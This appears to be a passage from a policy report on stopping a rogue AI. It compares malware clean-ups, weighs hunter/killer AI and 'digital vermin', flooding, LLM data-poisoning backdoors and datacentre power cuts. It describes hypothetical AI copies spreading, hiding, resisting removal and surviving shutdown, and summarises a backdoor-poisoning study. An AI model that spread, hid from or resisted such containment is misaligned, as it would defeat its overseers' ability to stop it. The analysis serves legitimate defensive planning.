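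The FBI first tested the commands to make sure they wouldn't affect anything else on the computers. It also needed warrants to alter machines whose owners hadn't asked for help. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then, 16 months after the discovery of the server, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, and the FBI was notifying their owners through their internet providers. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, so a worldwide operation would need equivalent authority in every country involved.

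An AI emergency might not allow 16 months. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted rapid technical analysis of the attack and a response plan prepared beforehand. Such a plan could settle who may enter which computers, saving much of the time the PlugX operation took.

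Malware can come back after it has been successfully removed. In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to break into computers and sell access to them. The police then used those servers to send infected machines an update that uninstalled Emotet in April. By November, criminals had rebuilt it and were infecting computers again.

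People removing Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, faced a similar problem on individual machines. Organisations told the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, that cleaned computers had become infected again after a restart, so the group produced a "vaccination" tool as well as a removal tool. Microsoft had already released a patch for the security hole Conficker first used, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009.

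Conficker is also the best-documented case of a long clean-up. Security companies and other organisations took control of the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, which largely cut the worm off from its creators. This contained Conficker but did not remove it, and more than five million computers were still infected in early 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) followed the infection in 62 countries until September 2014, when nearly a million machines still had it. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year once the decline had begun. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

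Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help notify the owners of infected machines and remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker declined. Infected machines seemed to be cleaned even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, one of the vulnerable systems. Internet providers may have seen little point in spending money to remove a worm that no longer did anything. If so, they were probably mistaken, because many of the same machines also seemed to be infected with newer and more dangerous malware.

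A clear example of removal failing to outpace copying is Mozi, a network of infected routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023, an unknown party sent the devices a kill-switch program that replaced the malware and shut down its activity. The operation was widely described as a complete takedown, but *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in an earlier study of 2022.

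The median infection lasted only about ten hours, but the number of infected devices remained stable because they kept infecting others. No one appeared to be maintaining the malware, which still relied on old security flaws. In September 2025, the number of infected devices on one Pakistani provider's network rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues think this may have happened because people connected old, vulnerable equipment. A cleanup that missed even one copy would therefore not be enough, because that copy could infect vulnerable devices that people connect later.

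Checking the result was easier in these cases than it would be for an AI. Infected Conficker machines regularly contacted addresses that the defenders controlled, so researchers could count them. The counts were rough, though, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses, so one machine can appear several times. A stored AI model doesn't contact any address, so defenders who stopped finding copies would have to decide whether none were left or the rest were too well hidden. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay quiet, which would make it very tempting to declare success and reconnect everything.

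### Where the comparison with malware fails

Some differences between AI and malware would make the defenders' job easier. Mozi can run on a home router, but far fewer machines can run a large model, and many of them belong to companies whose technical staff might notice someone else using their chips. Governments would presumably also make a greater effort. Internet providers could ignore Conficker because it was dormant, so its slow decline is probably a poor guide to how fast a determined clean-up could go.

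The main reason an AI could be harder to contain than malware is that a single surviving copy matters more. Society could tolerate nearly a million computers infected with Conficker because the worm relied on instructions that never came. An AI agent can plan its own actions, so one running copy might be enough to start the spread again. Removing 99 per cent of infections would be an extraordinary success against malware but might still fail to contain an AI.

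An AI could also respond to the clean-up, whereas Conficker's creators had abandoned the malware and Mozi's apparently had too. In the PlugX case, the defenders had captured the server that sent the commands, and the malware could delete itself. A model's weights contain no self-delete command, and its copies might not receive commands from a central server.

People generally want malware off their computers, but someone who has downloaded an openly published model has usually done so on purpose and may have built a business on it. If that model turned out to be dangerous, defenders would have to remove copies from people who wanted to keep them and had broken no law. A search for exact matches to the original file would also miss copies that someone had compressed or trained further.

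### Hunter/killer AI

If people are too slow to find and remove the copies, another AI might do it for them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers this possibility in a RAND paper on methods that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with global reach. His "hunter/killer AI" would spread between computers as the rogue AI had done, and delete the rogue AI wherever it found it. (He also discusses "digital vermin", programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power instead of deleting it.)

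A hunter/killer AI would have to meet three requirements:

- It must be good enough at hacking to enter new systems, remain there and run its own programs.
- It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing resources of its own.
- It must stay under human control, or at least be effectively aligned with human interests.

Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume the first requirement could be met, because the rogue AI would already have shown that such hacking was possible. He mainly doubts whether one system could meet the other two. A hunter that had to wait for human approval, or could use only a limited set of methods, might lose to an opponent without those restrictions. Giving it the same independence as the rogue AI would remove that disadvantage, but might create a second system nobody could control. He considers using a separate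 AI to supervise the hunter, but notes that this could also make it too weak to win.

The hunter might have an important advantage in computing power, because it could openly use entire datacentres, while a rogue AI would have to steal resources from many devices and overcome their defences. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable.

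That advantage would depend on the defenders still controlling the large datacentres and keeping them running. It would therefore be greatest against an AI that had spread to many small machines, and least against one that had taken over a major cloud provider. Using a hunter also conflicts with some methods of containment. Shutting down datacentres would deprive the hunter of computing power, and shutting down the internet would stop it reaching the machines it was meant to clean. Vermeer imagines using the hunter first and restricting the internet afterwards to limit any further spread. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first, because a hunter can't immediately cut off the power, networks and computers that a rogue AI depends on. His order stops the damage sooner, but some network connections would have to stay open for the hunter.

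A hunter would speed up the search but wouldn't solve all of its problems. It couldn't reach an unplugged drive, and it would still need legal authority to enter computers around the world unless governments chose to ignore the law. It would also leave copies of itself on every machine it entered. If people lost control of it, they would have to remove those copies too, and the last one would be just as hard to find.

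Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but considers them more likely to work than the other options he examines, a global internet shutdown and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Gruetzemacher also treats the hunter AI as hypothetical and says more research is needed to find out whether it could work in practice. The strongest argument for that research is that human teams have taken years to remove far simpler programs that weren't trying to evade them. The main argument for caution is that the research would involve building an AI that can break into other people's computers and spread without their permission, which is much of what makes a rogue AI dangerous.

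## Flooding an AI system with traffic or data

Removing copies of an AI requires access to the machines that hold them. Flooding appears not to require this access, because an attacker can send traffic to a computer without being able to log in to it. But people use "flooding" to mean four different things, which affect different parts of a system.

An attacker can fill a network connection with so much traffic that nothing else gets through. An attacker can also send more requests than the servers can process, even when the connection has spare capacity. Both are *denial-of-service attacks*, which overload a system so that it can't serve its users. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack comes from many machines at once. Some inputs make a model compute for far longer than normal, so a few of them occupy as much hardware as many ordinary requests. Junk or poisoned data in a model's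 training material can change what the model learns.

| What the flood consists of | What it exhausts or alters | When the effect ends | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The connection | When the traffic stops or someone filters it out | Filtering and spare capacity |
| Requests | Servers and network equipment | When the requests stop, plus any time for repairs | Authentication and rate limits |
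| Costly inputs | Time on the accelerators | When the computation finishes or reaches a limit | A compute budget for each request |
| Training data | The weights that the training produces | When the developer retrains the model or returns to an earlier checkpoint | Data filtering |

None of the four deletes the weights. Training on bad data produces worse weights, but earlier checkpoints and finished models stay as they were.

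### The largest traffic floods

The largest denial-of-service attack publicly reported by late 2026 took place in November 2025. It peaked at 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps) and lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). That is 3,140 times the capacity of the 10-gigabit link in the Mistral example. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, detected and blocked the attack automatically.

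Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* (2026) gives the company's network capacity as 500 Tbps, nearly 16 times the size of the record attack. This ratio slightly overstates the protection, because the capacity is spread over more than 330 cities and an attack may hit some of them harder than others. Still, traffic alone is unlikely to overwhelm a service behind a network this large.

A service without such protection is much easier to overwhelm. Cloudflare (2026) estimates in its *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026* that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected datacentres offline. The record attack was 314 times the 100-gigabit figure. Both estimates are rules of thumb from a company that sells protection, and a large AI datacentre probably has better connections than most.

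Floods are usually short. In the third quarter of 2026, 96 per cent of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked ended in under ten minutes. But one attack in August 2026 lasted 49.7 hours, and TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* describes an attack on a betting company that peaked above 2 Tbps and surged repeatedly for more than 40 minutes. The disruption can also outlast the traffic. Cloudflare has seen short bursts cause faults that took hours or days to resolve, but the same model comes back once service is restored.

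Anyone using a flood to contain an AI would therefore have to sustain it for as long as the danger lasted, and would need a great many machines to send it from. Criminals hijack the machines they use. The botnet behind the record attack included more than two million hijacked Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions. A government could build its own capacity, but its traffic would still cross other people's networks. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), an article on data from the security company Netscout, reports that some floods have disabled parts of routers, which can disconnect customers who were not targets.

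Police can act against the botnets that send the traffic. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department announced a court-authorised operation to disrupt the servers controlling four large botnets, alongside action in Canada and Germany against the people who ran them. Attacks above 1 Tbps rose sixfold just after the operation, from 130 in the first quarter to 805 in the second, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the operation may explain the fall, but the earlier rise fits that explanation poorly.

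### Exhausting the servers

According to Help Net Security, a flood can exhaust the resources of a firewall or a load balancer, which shares out requests among servers, while the connection still has spare capacity.

AI services are especially vulnerable to flooding because answering a question takes a model much more computation than sending out a stored web page. TechRadar reports a bot attack on an online shop that lasted more than two weeks and generated over 178 million requests. Over two weeks, that averages about 147 requests per second, which many large websites could handle. At that rate, a chatbot that took ten seconds per answer would be processing about 1,470 bot requests at any moment, in addition to those from real users.

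The usual remedy is to reject hostile requests before they reach the model. Authentication lets a front-end server discard any request that doesn't come from a valid account, using few computing resources. Rate limits then cap how much each account can request. Traffic filters detect sources or patterns that distinguish the attack from normal use, though Help Net Security warns that broad blocking can disrupt real customers when an attack involves many addresses. As a last resort, the operator can take the service offline, which protects the equipment but causes the outage the attacker wanted.

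Many systems don't have all of these defences. Netscout found that internet providers took action against only about 23 per cent of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026. A rogue AI running on a small company's server might therefore be fairly easy to cut off for a while if someone knew the server's address, but the company would lose its connection too.

Even a successful flood may not stop the AI from working. It keeps customers out, but programs inside the datacentre can still exchange data over the internal network. With fewer customers to answer, more accelerators may be free for whatever else the model is doing. If the AI is dangerous because of what it does by itself, cutting off its users could increase the danger.

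An overload can also hinder the people trying to stop the system. In December 2024 OpenAI installed new monitoring software that accidentally overwhelmed the control system of its server clusters. OpenAI's services were down for more than four hours, partly because the overload kept engineers from reaching the controls they needed to remove the software. A deliberate flood that reached the same controls could delay a shutdown in the same way.

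### Outages of AI services

Attacks seem to have interrupted AI services, although the evidence about who caused the interruptions is limited. ChatGPT had intermittent outages over about a day in November 2023. OpenAI attributed them to an abnormal traffic pattern that looked like a DDoS attack, and a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. However, OpenAI had launched popular new features two days before the main outage, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that demand might make the service unstable. An attack probably contributed, but its share of the disruption is unclear.

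The Chinese company DeepSeek limited new registrations in January 2025, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, so a rush of genuine users must have added to the load. The company did not name an attacker. Its statement is good evidence that it believed it was under attack, but weak evidence of how much damage the attack did.

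Cloudflare reported that attack traffic against AI companies rose by as much as 347 per cent from one month to the next in September 2025. A large percentage rise can start from a very low level, and traffic that a filter blocks causes no outage, so the figure doesn't show how effective the attacks were. In both the ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases, the service recovered with no lasting harm to the model, as expected from an attack that doesn't alter the weights.

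### Inputs that take a long time to process

A model that reasons before answering can use many times more computation on one question than on another of the same length, because it reasons for longer. Researchers have looked for inputs that exploit this difference.

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, in *Sponge Examples* (2021), raised the energy that language and vision models used by a factor of 10 to 200. They also increased the response time of Microsoft's online translator from about a millisecond to six seconds in a test. Kumar, Roh and colleagues, in *OverThink* (2025), slowed reasoning models by up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another, while the answers remained correct. These are the largest effects the researchers found, and companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the figures are a poor guide to how an average input would affect a current system.

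If such inputs make up a share *f* of requests to a busy service, and each takes *k* times as long as normal, the average request takes 1 − *f* + *fk* times as long. The service can then handle 1/(1 − *f* + *fk*) of its usual number of requests. The table uses the factor of 46 for *k* and compares the result with a service that stops every request once it has taken five times as long as normal.

| Share of costly requests | Capacity left with no limit | Capacity left with a limit of five times normal |
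|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 10% | 18% | 71% |

A limit on computation, called a *compute budget*, removes most of the problem, but a strict budget makes the model less useful because some legitimate questions need a lot of computation. Charging for computation also discourages attackers, unless someone else is paying, as with a stolen account or a free service.

The main difficulty with flooding a rogue AI to stop it is that the AI would have to accept the input and keep working on it. The program running the model can abandon a slow task and move on to the next, which ends the effect.

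### Systems with no public interface

Traffic floods, request floods and computationally demanding inputs all have to reach the system. A public chatbot must accept messages from strangers, so an attacker always has some way to reach it. The computers in a training run read data from their own storage and exchange results over an internal network, so they can keep working even if the site loses its outside connection. Flooding a company's website would inconvenience its customers but wouldn't stop the training run.

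A finished model that only the developer's staff can use is similarly hard to reach, and some of the most worrying systems are unreleased. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were using an unreleased OpenAI model in an internal test, so blocking ChatGPT's public servers would not have stopped them.

A copy that has spread to a hijacked computer may not have a public interface either. It can contact other machines and ignore any traffic it didn't request. If defenders know the computer's address, they can flood its connection with traffic to cut the copy off, but they could usually ask the internet provider to disconnect the machine instead, which would be more reliable and wouldn't disturb the provider's other customers.

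An AI agent with no public interface isn't completely protected from flooding, because it may still take in outside text by reading web pages or email. But it chooses what to read, and an attacker who doesn't know where it is or what it is doing can't count on reaching it.

### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means planting material in a source of training data so that a model trained on it behaves differently. It can affect a model that accepts no outside traffic, because developers collect much of their training data from the public web. It acts much more slowly than a flood of traffic, since it has no effect until a developer collects the data and trains a model on it.

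Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. For the largest models, even a small percentage would be an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to implant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

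The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers measured how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant the text was noticeably damaged, and all the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended up above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

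The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in other experiments in the paper, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to gibberish.

The finding is alarming for developers, but it doesn't mean that 250 documents can disable an AI. The researchers designed the backdoor to stay hidden, so the models wrote normal text without the trigger. Someone who wanted to stop a poisoned model would have to get the trigger into its input, and would spoil only the text that followed. The program running the model could discard that text and start again with a different input.

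It is also uncertain how far the result extends. Mistral Large 4 has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to get past a developer's filters. Further training may also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the language-switching trigger slowly became less reliable. The rate depended on how they had implanted the trigger, but they had too few cases to say why.

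Making a model worse at everything would probably take far more data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. An attacker would need 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the same length, to turn 1 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data into junk. Developers already remove duplicates and low-quality text from web data, and they would notice this much junk more easily than a few hundred documents. They could then filter it out and resume from a checkpoint saved before the damage. This would take time and money, which might be enough for a state that only wanted to delay a rival, but the state could not be sure in advance that the rival would use the data.

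Poisoned data can't affect a model that has finished training unless someone trains it further, so poisoning is no use in an emergency. A developer could, in principle, prepare for one by implanting a backdoor in its own model, so that a secret phrase would make even a stolen copy produce gibberish. But the thief might remove the backdoor by further training, or keep the phrase from reaching the model. Anyone who learned the phrase could also use it to disrupt the service for customers.

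### Digital vermin

The methods above try to overload an AI from outside. RAND's paper on countering a rogue AI considers overloading it from within, with programs that would spread to the same computers and use up their resources. Vermeer calls these programs *digital vermin* and credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist, who originally imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. They might slow down a rogue AI in the way that a competing species can slow down an invasive one by eating the same food.

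The vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and fill the processors with useless calculations. Vermeer compares them to malware that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that they would produce nothing of value.

Vermeer sets out three characteristics that such a tool would need:

- enough hacking ability to enter new systems, stay there and run its own programs
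- the ability to modify itself well enough to colonise unfamiliar systems and compete with the rogue AI
- ideally, a built-in kill switch for halting or removing it after the crisis

He expects the hacking ability to be available, as he does for a hunter/killer AI. But this assumes that the rogue AI had not secured its machines against the vermin after taking them over, which it would have good reason to do if it needed sole control of them.

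Vermeer is less sure that the vermin could compete. They would have to change faster than the rogue AI could find ways to remove them, and a sufficiently capable AI might eradicate them. The vermin would be at a particular disadvantage on a machine where the AI had full administrative control, since it could end any program it didn't recognise.

The damage would depend on which resource the vermin took. If they used 90 per cent of a machine's processing time, the AI would run at about a tenth of its normal speed, which might give people time but would not stop it. Taking memory could have a sharper effect, because a large model can't run normally unless its weights fit. In the Mistral example, the version with one byte per parameter left only 78 GB free on eight accelerators, so it would not fit if vermin took more than that before it loaded. The official 4-bit version, at about 610 GB, would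 still fit unless they took far more.

Clearing the vermin from a machine would restore the AI's full speed, since its weights would still be on the drive. The vermin would also harm everyone else who relied on the infected machines. Programs that spread by themselves and adapt to new systems could easily reach computers that the rogue AI had never reached, including those of hospitals or power companies.

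A kill switch would limit this harm, but Vermeer treats it as optional. The rogue AI might discover the switch and use it to remove the vermin, and in a sufficiently desperate emergency people might leave recovery for later. Omitting the switch would be a serious risk, because human technicians would later have to clear the same machines of vermin that are good at surviving a powerful AI's attempts to remove them.

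## Cutting the electricity supply

Digital vermin would have to compete with a rogue AI for its processors, whereas cutting the electricity to those processors would stop the AI from computing at all, however capable it is. Cutting the supply is difficult because datacentre owners spend heavily to prevent outages.

### Batteries, generators and private power plants

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids. Its January 2025 *Incident Review* explains that when the grid supply falters, a datacentre's *uninterruptible power supply* takes over instantly. Some buildings use large battery banks, each supporting 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) of equipment, and others use small batteries in every rack of servers. A third design uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

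The batteries only have to cover a brief disturbance or the time it takes to start the backup generators, so they last for minutes. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. At roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW datacentre would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which is about 20 large tanker lorries. A site with two days' fuel would outlast most ordinary power cuts, but it would depend on deliveries in a longer one.

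Not every site has this much protection. A company that serves customers around the clock has good reason to buy generators for the whole building, but one that uses a building only for training might accept occasional interruptions to save money. Some AI companies, however, produce their own electricity. xAI, for example, has run its Memphis datacentre partly on gas turbines at the site. A grid failure might not interrupt such a campus.

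If every source of power fails, the machines shut down and every copy running on them stops. The stored weights and checkpoints survive, although a checkpoint the system was saving at that moment may be unusable.

### What a power cut costs a training run

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes during a 90-day training run, and the power fails at a random moment. The run loses between 0 and 30 minutes of work, or 15 minutes on average. It also loses the time without power and the time engineers need to restart it. The average delay is therefore

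delay = *s* + *c*/2 + *r*

where *s* is how long the machines are off, *c* is the interval between checkpoints and *r* is the time the restart takes. The table assumes that a restart takes two hours.

| Length of grid failure | Backup beyond the batteries | Time machines are off | Average delay to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 1 hour | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 3 days | None | 3 days | 3 days 2 hours |
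| 3 days | Generators with one day's fuel | 2 days | 2 days 2 hours |
| 3 days | Generators with over three days' fuel | None | None |

A three-day power cut with no generators makes the run take about 3.4 per cent longer. If the computing for the whole run is worth $100 million, the 15 minutes of lost work are worth about $12,000 and the idle time about $3.4 million. Saving checkpoints more often would hardly reduce the total cost, because nearly all of it comes from waiting for the power to return. A developer might avoid losing the 15 minutes if the batteries last long enough to save a final checkpoint.

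Developers are used to recovering from interruptions. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, nearly eight a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. Training still made progress more than 90 per cent of the time. An outage of several days is much longer than a typical hardware fault, but engineers recover from it in the same way.

Cutting the power to a rival's training run would delay it by a few days at most, unless the attacking state could keep the power off. To delay it longer, the state would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace, for example by bombing the datacentre and the power equipment inside it.

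### Lawful disconnection and the Texas law

A datacentre's operator can shut off both the grid connection and the generators. If an AI had locked the staff out of the software controls, people on the site could still disconnect the machines by hand. A utility can cut the grid connection from outside, but it doesn't control its customer's generators. A government could order the operator and the utility to act together if it had the legal power.

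The clearest law on disconnecting datacentres deals with electricity shortages. Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), signed in June 2025, covers large customers on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). According to Utility Dive, datacentres and other large, non-critical customers must accept *curtailment*, a compulsory cut in their supply, during "firm load shed". This is when, in an emergency, the grid operator has to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the system running.

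The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to agree a procedure for cutting a customer's power, and to install any necessary equipment, before they connect the customer. Where feasible, they must also consult the customer so that the cut is orderly. The duty applies only to customers that connect after 31 December 2025, so it excludes datacentres that were already on the grid. It also exempts critical industrial sites and critical natural gas facilities.

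Before firm load shed begins, ERCOT can also have the utility order some large sites either to run their backup generators or to reduce their consumption. This applies to new or expanded sites above 75 MW whose generators can meet at least half of their demand. All new or expanded sites above 75 MW must report their backup generators. ERCOT must use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market before it gives such an order. A separate, voluntary programme pays large customers to use less electricity in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

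These powers are much better suited to relieving an electricity shortage than to stopping an AI. A datacentre that switches to its own generators leaves more power for everyone else, but it can obey ERCOT's order this way without turning off any chips. Nothing in the bill forbids it to keep its generators running after the utility disconnects it during firm load shed. Texas officials also cannot use the law merely because an AI system has become dangerous.

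Still, the preparations could be useful in an AI emergency. A utility that already has the equipment and a procedure for disconnecting one datacentre can do so without blacking out the surrounding town. A law meant for AI would also have to cover the generators. The emergency authority over infrastructure that Perez proposes would achieve little at a well-supplied site if it covered only the grid connection.

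### The sudden loss of datacentre load in Virginia

Even a lawful disconnection can disrupt the grid if it is abrupt. Power stations must continuously match their output to consumption. When a large load suddenly disconnects, they briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. High voltage can damage equipment or trigger protective systems that disconnect other customers.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused a series of brief voltage dips in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of datacentres. About 1,500 MW of datacentre load left the grid at once, from 60 sites according to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The datacentres' own protective systems had detected the dips and moved them to backup power, without the utility disconnecting any of them.

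Grid frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid's reliability, so "narrowly avoided power cuts" seems too strong. NERC was more worried about future events, because datacentres were growing quickly and grid planners had prepared for suddenly losing power stations, but not for losing this much demand at once. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares the size of such a loss to a large nuclear power plant.

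A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. That morning, about 3,800 MW of datacentre load in Virginia switched to backup power after another line fault. Total demand on the system fell by nearly 4 per cent, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. Voltage rose when the first datacentres disconnected, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM reduced generation and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls the event the largest load transfer PJM has experienced and thinks the likely cause was how the datacentres respond to changes in voltage.

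These events are also some of the best evidence of how well backup power works. In 2024, about 1,260 MW of datacentre load stayed off the grid for hours, partly because staff at some datacentres had to reconnect them by hand. The datacentres' batteries could not have lasted that long, so generators must have taken over. If the utility had deliberately cut off the same datacentres to stop an AI, it would have disturbed the grid in the same way, and the AI would probably have kept running.

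A planned shutdown can avoid most of the disturbance by reducing the load in steps while power stations reduce their output, but in an emergency there might be no time for this. The grid would probably cope with the sudden loss of a single campus of a few hundred megawatts, since PJM has coped with losing several times that amount. Disconnecting every datacentre in northern Virginia at once would be much riskier. Reconnection should also be gradual, and NERC recommends that grid operators agree in advance with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect.

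On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by 31 December. PJM expects that requirements on how large a disturbance datacentres must tolerate will follow in 2027. These requirements are meant to keep datacentres connected through minor faults, so they would not help anyone shut one down, but they might make a deliberate disconnection safer by reducing the chance that other datacentres leave the grid in response.

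### The attacks on Berlin's electricity supply

Saboteurs can't arrange an orderly shutdown, and they usually can't confine the damage to one customer. Two arson attacks in Berlin, for example, damaged electricity supplies shared by whole districts.

The first, on 9 September 2025, cut off around 50,000 households and businesses in the south-east of the city, according to the grid company, Stromnetz Berlin (*on the power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal*, 2025). The company said it restored power to the last of them after about 60 hours (*5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal*, 2025).

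The second attack, on 3 January 2026, cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin. Restoring everyone's power took more than four days, in snow and with night temperatures around −10 °C. *Resilienz in Berlin*, by an expert commission that the city's mayor appointed (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), calls it the most serious power cut in the city's post-war history, although it affected only about 3 per cent of the population.

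Neither attack seems to have been meant to stop a dangerous AI system. After the first, a letter from "some anarchists" denounced militarisation and capitalism and named a technology park as the target, according to the news report *What we know about the suspected arson that left thousands without power* (2025). The park housed technology companies, research institutes and firms with military links.

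The claim of responsibility for the January attack mentioned AI as a user of energy. *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck* (Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler, 2026) reports that the Volcano Group, a far-left organisation, cited the role of fossil fuels and AI in the climate crisis. In its letter, the group said its target was the fossil-fuel industry and denied that it had aimed to cause power cuts. The security authorities considered the letter authentic, according to The Star's *Berlin power grid attack caused by 'extreme leftists', officials say* (2026). *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that investigators had identified suspects by July 2026. The letter is evidence only of the motives the group wanted others to believe it had, but nobody has reported that either attack stopped an AI system.

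The harm to other people is much better documented. Replying to a parliamentary question from Weiß (2026), *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung*, the city government said that the area blacked out in January contained four hospitals, two clinics and 74 care facilities. Emergency crews took 136 patients from homes and care facilities to places that could look after them. The hospitals got their power back quickly, but crews then had to visit the care facilities to find out who depended on a ventilator and how cold the buildings were.

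Police said that an 83-year-old woman died during the blackout, but gave no details of the circumstances. The commission's report says that nobody was harmed. It is unclear whether the power cut contributed to her death.

Many homes lost their heating even though district heating or gas still reached nearly every building, because the systems had no electricity for ignition or for the circulation pump, which needs only 20 to 30 watts. About 95 per cent of Berlin's rooftop solar installations can't supply a building when the grid is down. Some emergency generators also failed. One at a police station broke down, and one at a fire station became overloaded, which left the fire station without heating or its computer systems for about two hours.

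### Who runs out of power first

The case for blacking out an area to stop a datacentre looks weaker when you compare how long different users can manage without the grid. The Berlin figures below come from the commission's report.

| User | Backup | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Most homes | None | Not at all |
| Mobile phone masts in Berlin | Batteries | About 30 minutes |
| One Berlin clinic | Generator with 1,800 litres of diesel | About 20 hours |
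| Virginia datacentres, July 2024 | Batteries, then generators | Hours, without running out |
| AI campus with its own power plant | Gas supply | As long as gas arrives |

An AI datacentre might have three days' fuel and share its grid supply with an area the size of the one in Berlin. Cutting that supply would leave 100,000 people without electricity, and many of them without heating, but the AI would work normally until the fourth day, or for longer if lorries could bring more diesel. The commission warns that a power cut also quickly affects water, gas and telephones. Losing telephones would hinder the people responding to the AI emergency.

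The commission estimates that if a major hospital had lost power for more than 60 hours, several hundred patients would have needed to move, and it says that Berlin has neither the vehicles nor the practised procedures for this. An attacker who planned a blackout long enough to exhaust a datacentre's generators would have to expect many hospitals' generators to run out first.

Disconnecting the datacentre and turning off its generators would stop the AI sooner and leave everyone else's power on. This is the better option whenever a government has lawful control of the site. A state acting against a rival doesn't have that control, and a power cut would delay the AI only briefly while harming civilians in the rival's country.

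A regional blackout makes more sense against an AI that has spread across many homes and offices, leaving no single site to disconnect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a possible last resort in such a case, but only as a subject for further research. It also says it is unclear whether such a system could be shut down at all. Laptops can run for hours on their batteries, and stored copies of the AI would survive on every machine. The grid would have to stay off until people had found those copies, or the AI could restart when the power returned. A nationwide shutdown would have the same problem on a larger scale.

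On-site power plants strengthen the case against blackouts. If a campus generates all its own electricity, cutting the public grid would harm its neighbours without affecting the AI. But a lawful shutdown would be easier to confine, because turning off a plant that supplies only the campus leaves homes and hospitals connected. If the campus isn't also using the public grid, turning off the plant doesn't suddenly remove a large load from it either. The authorities would need the cooperation of whoever runs the plant, or the legal power and the people to turn it off themselves.

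## Physical attacks on datacentres

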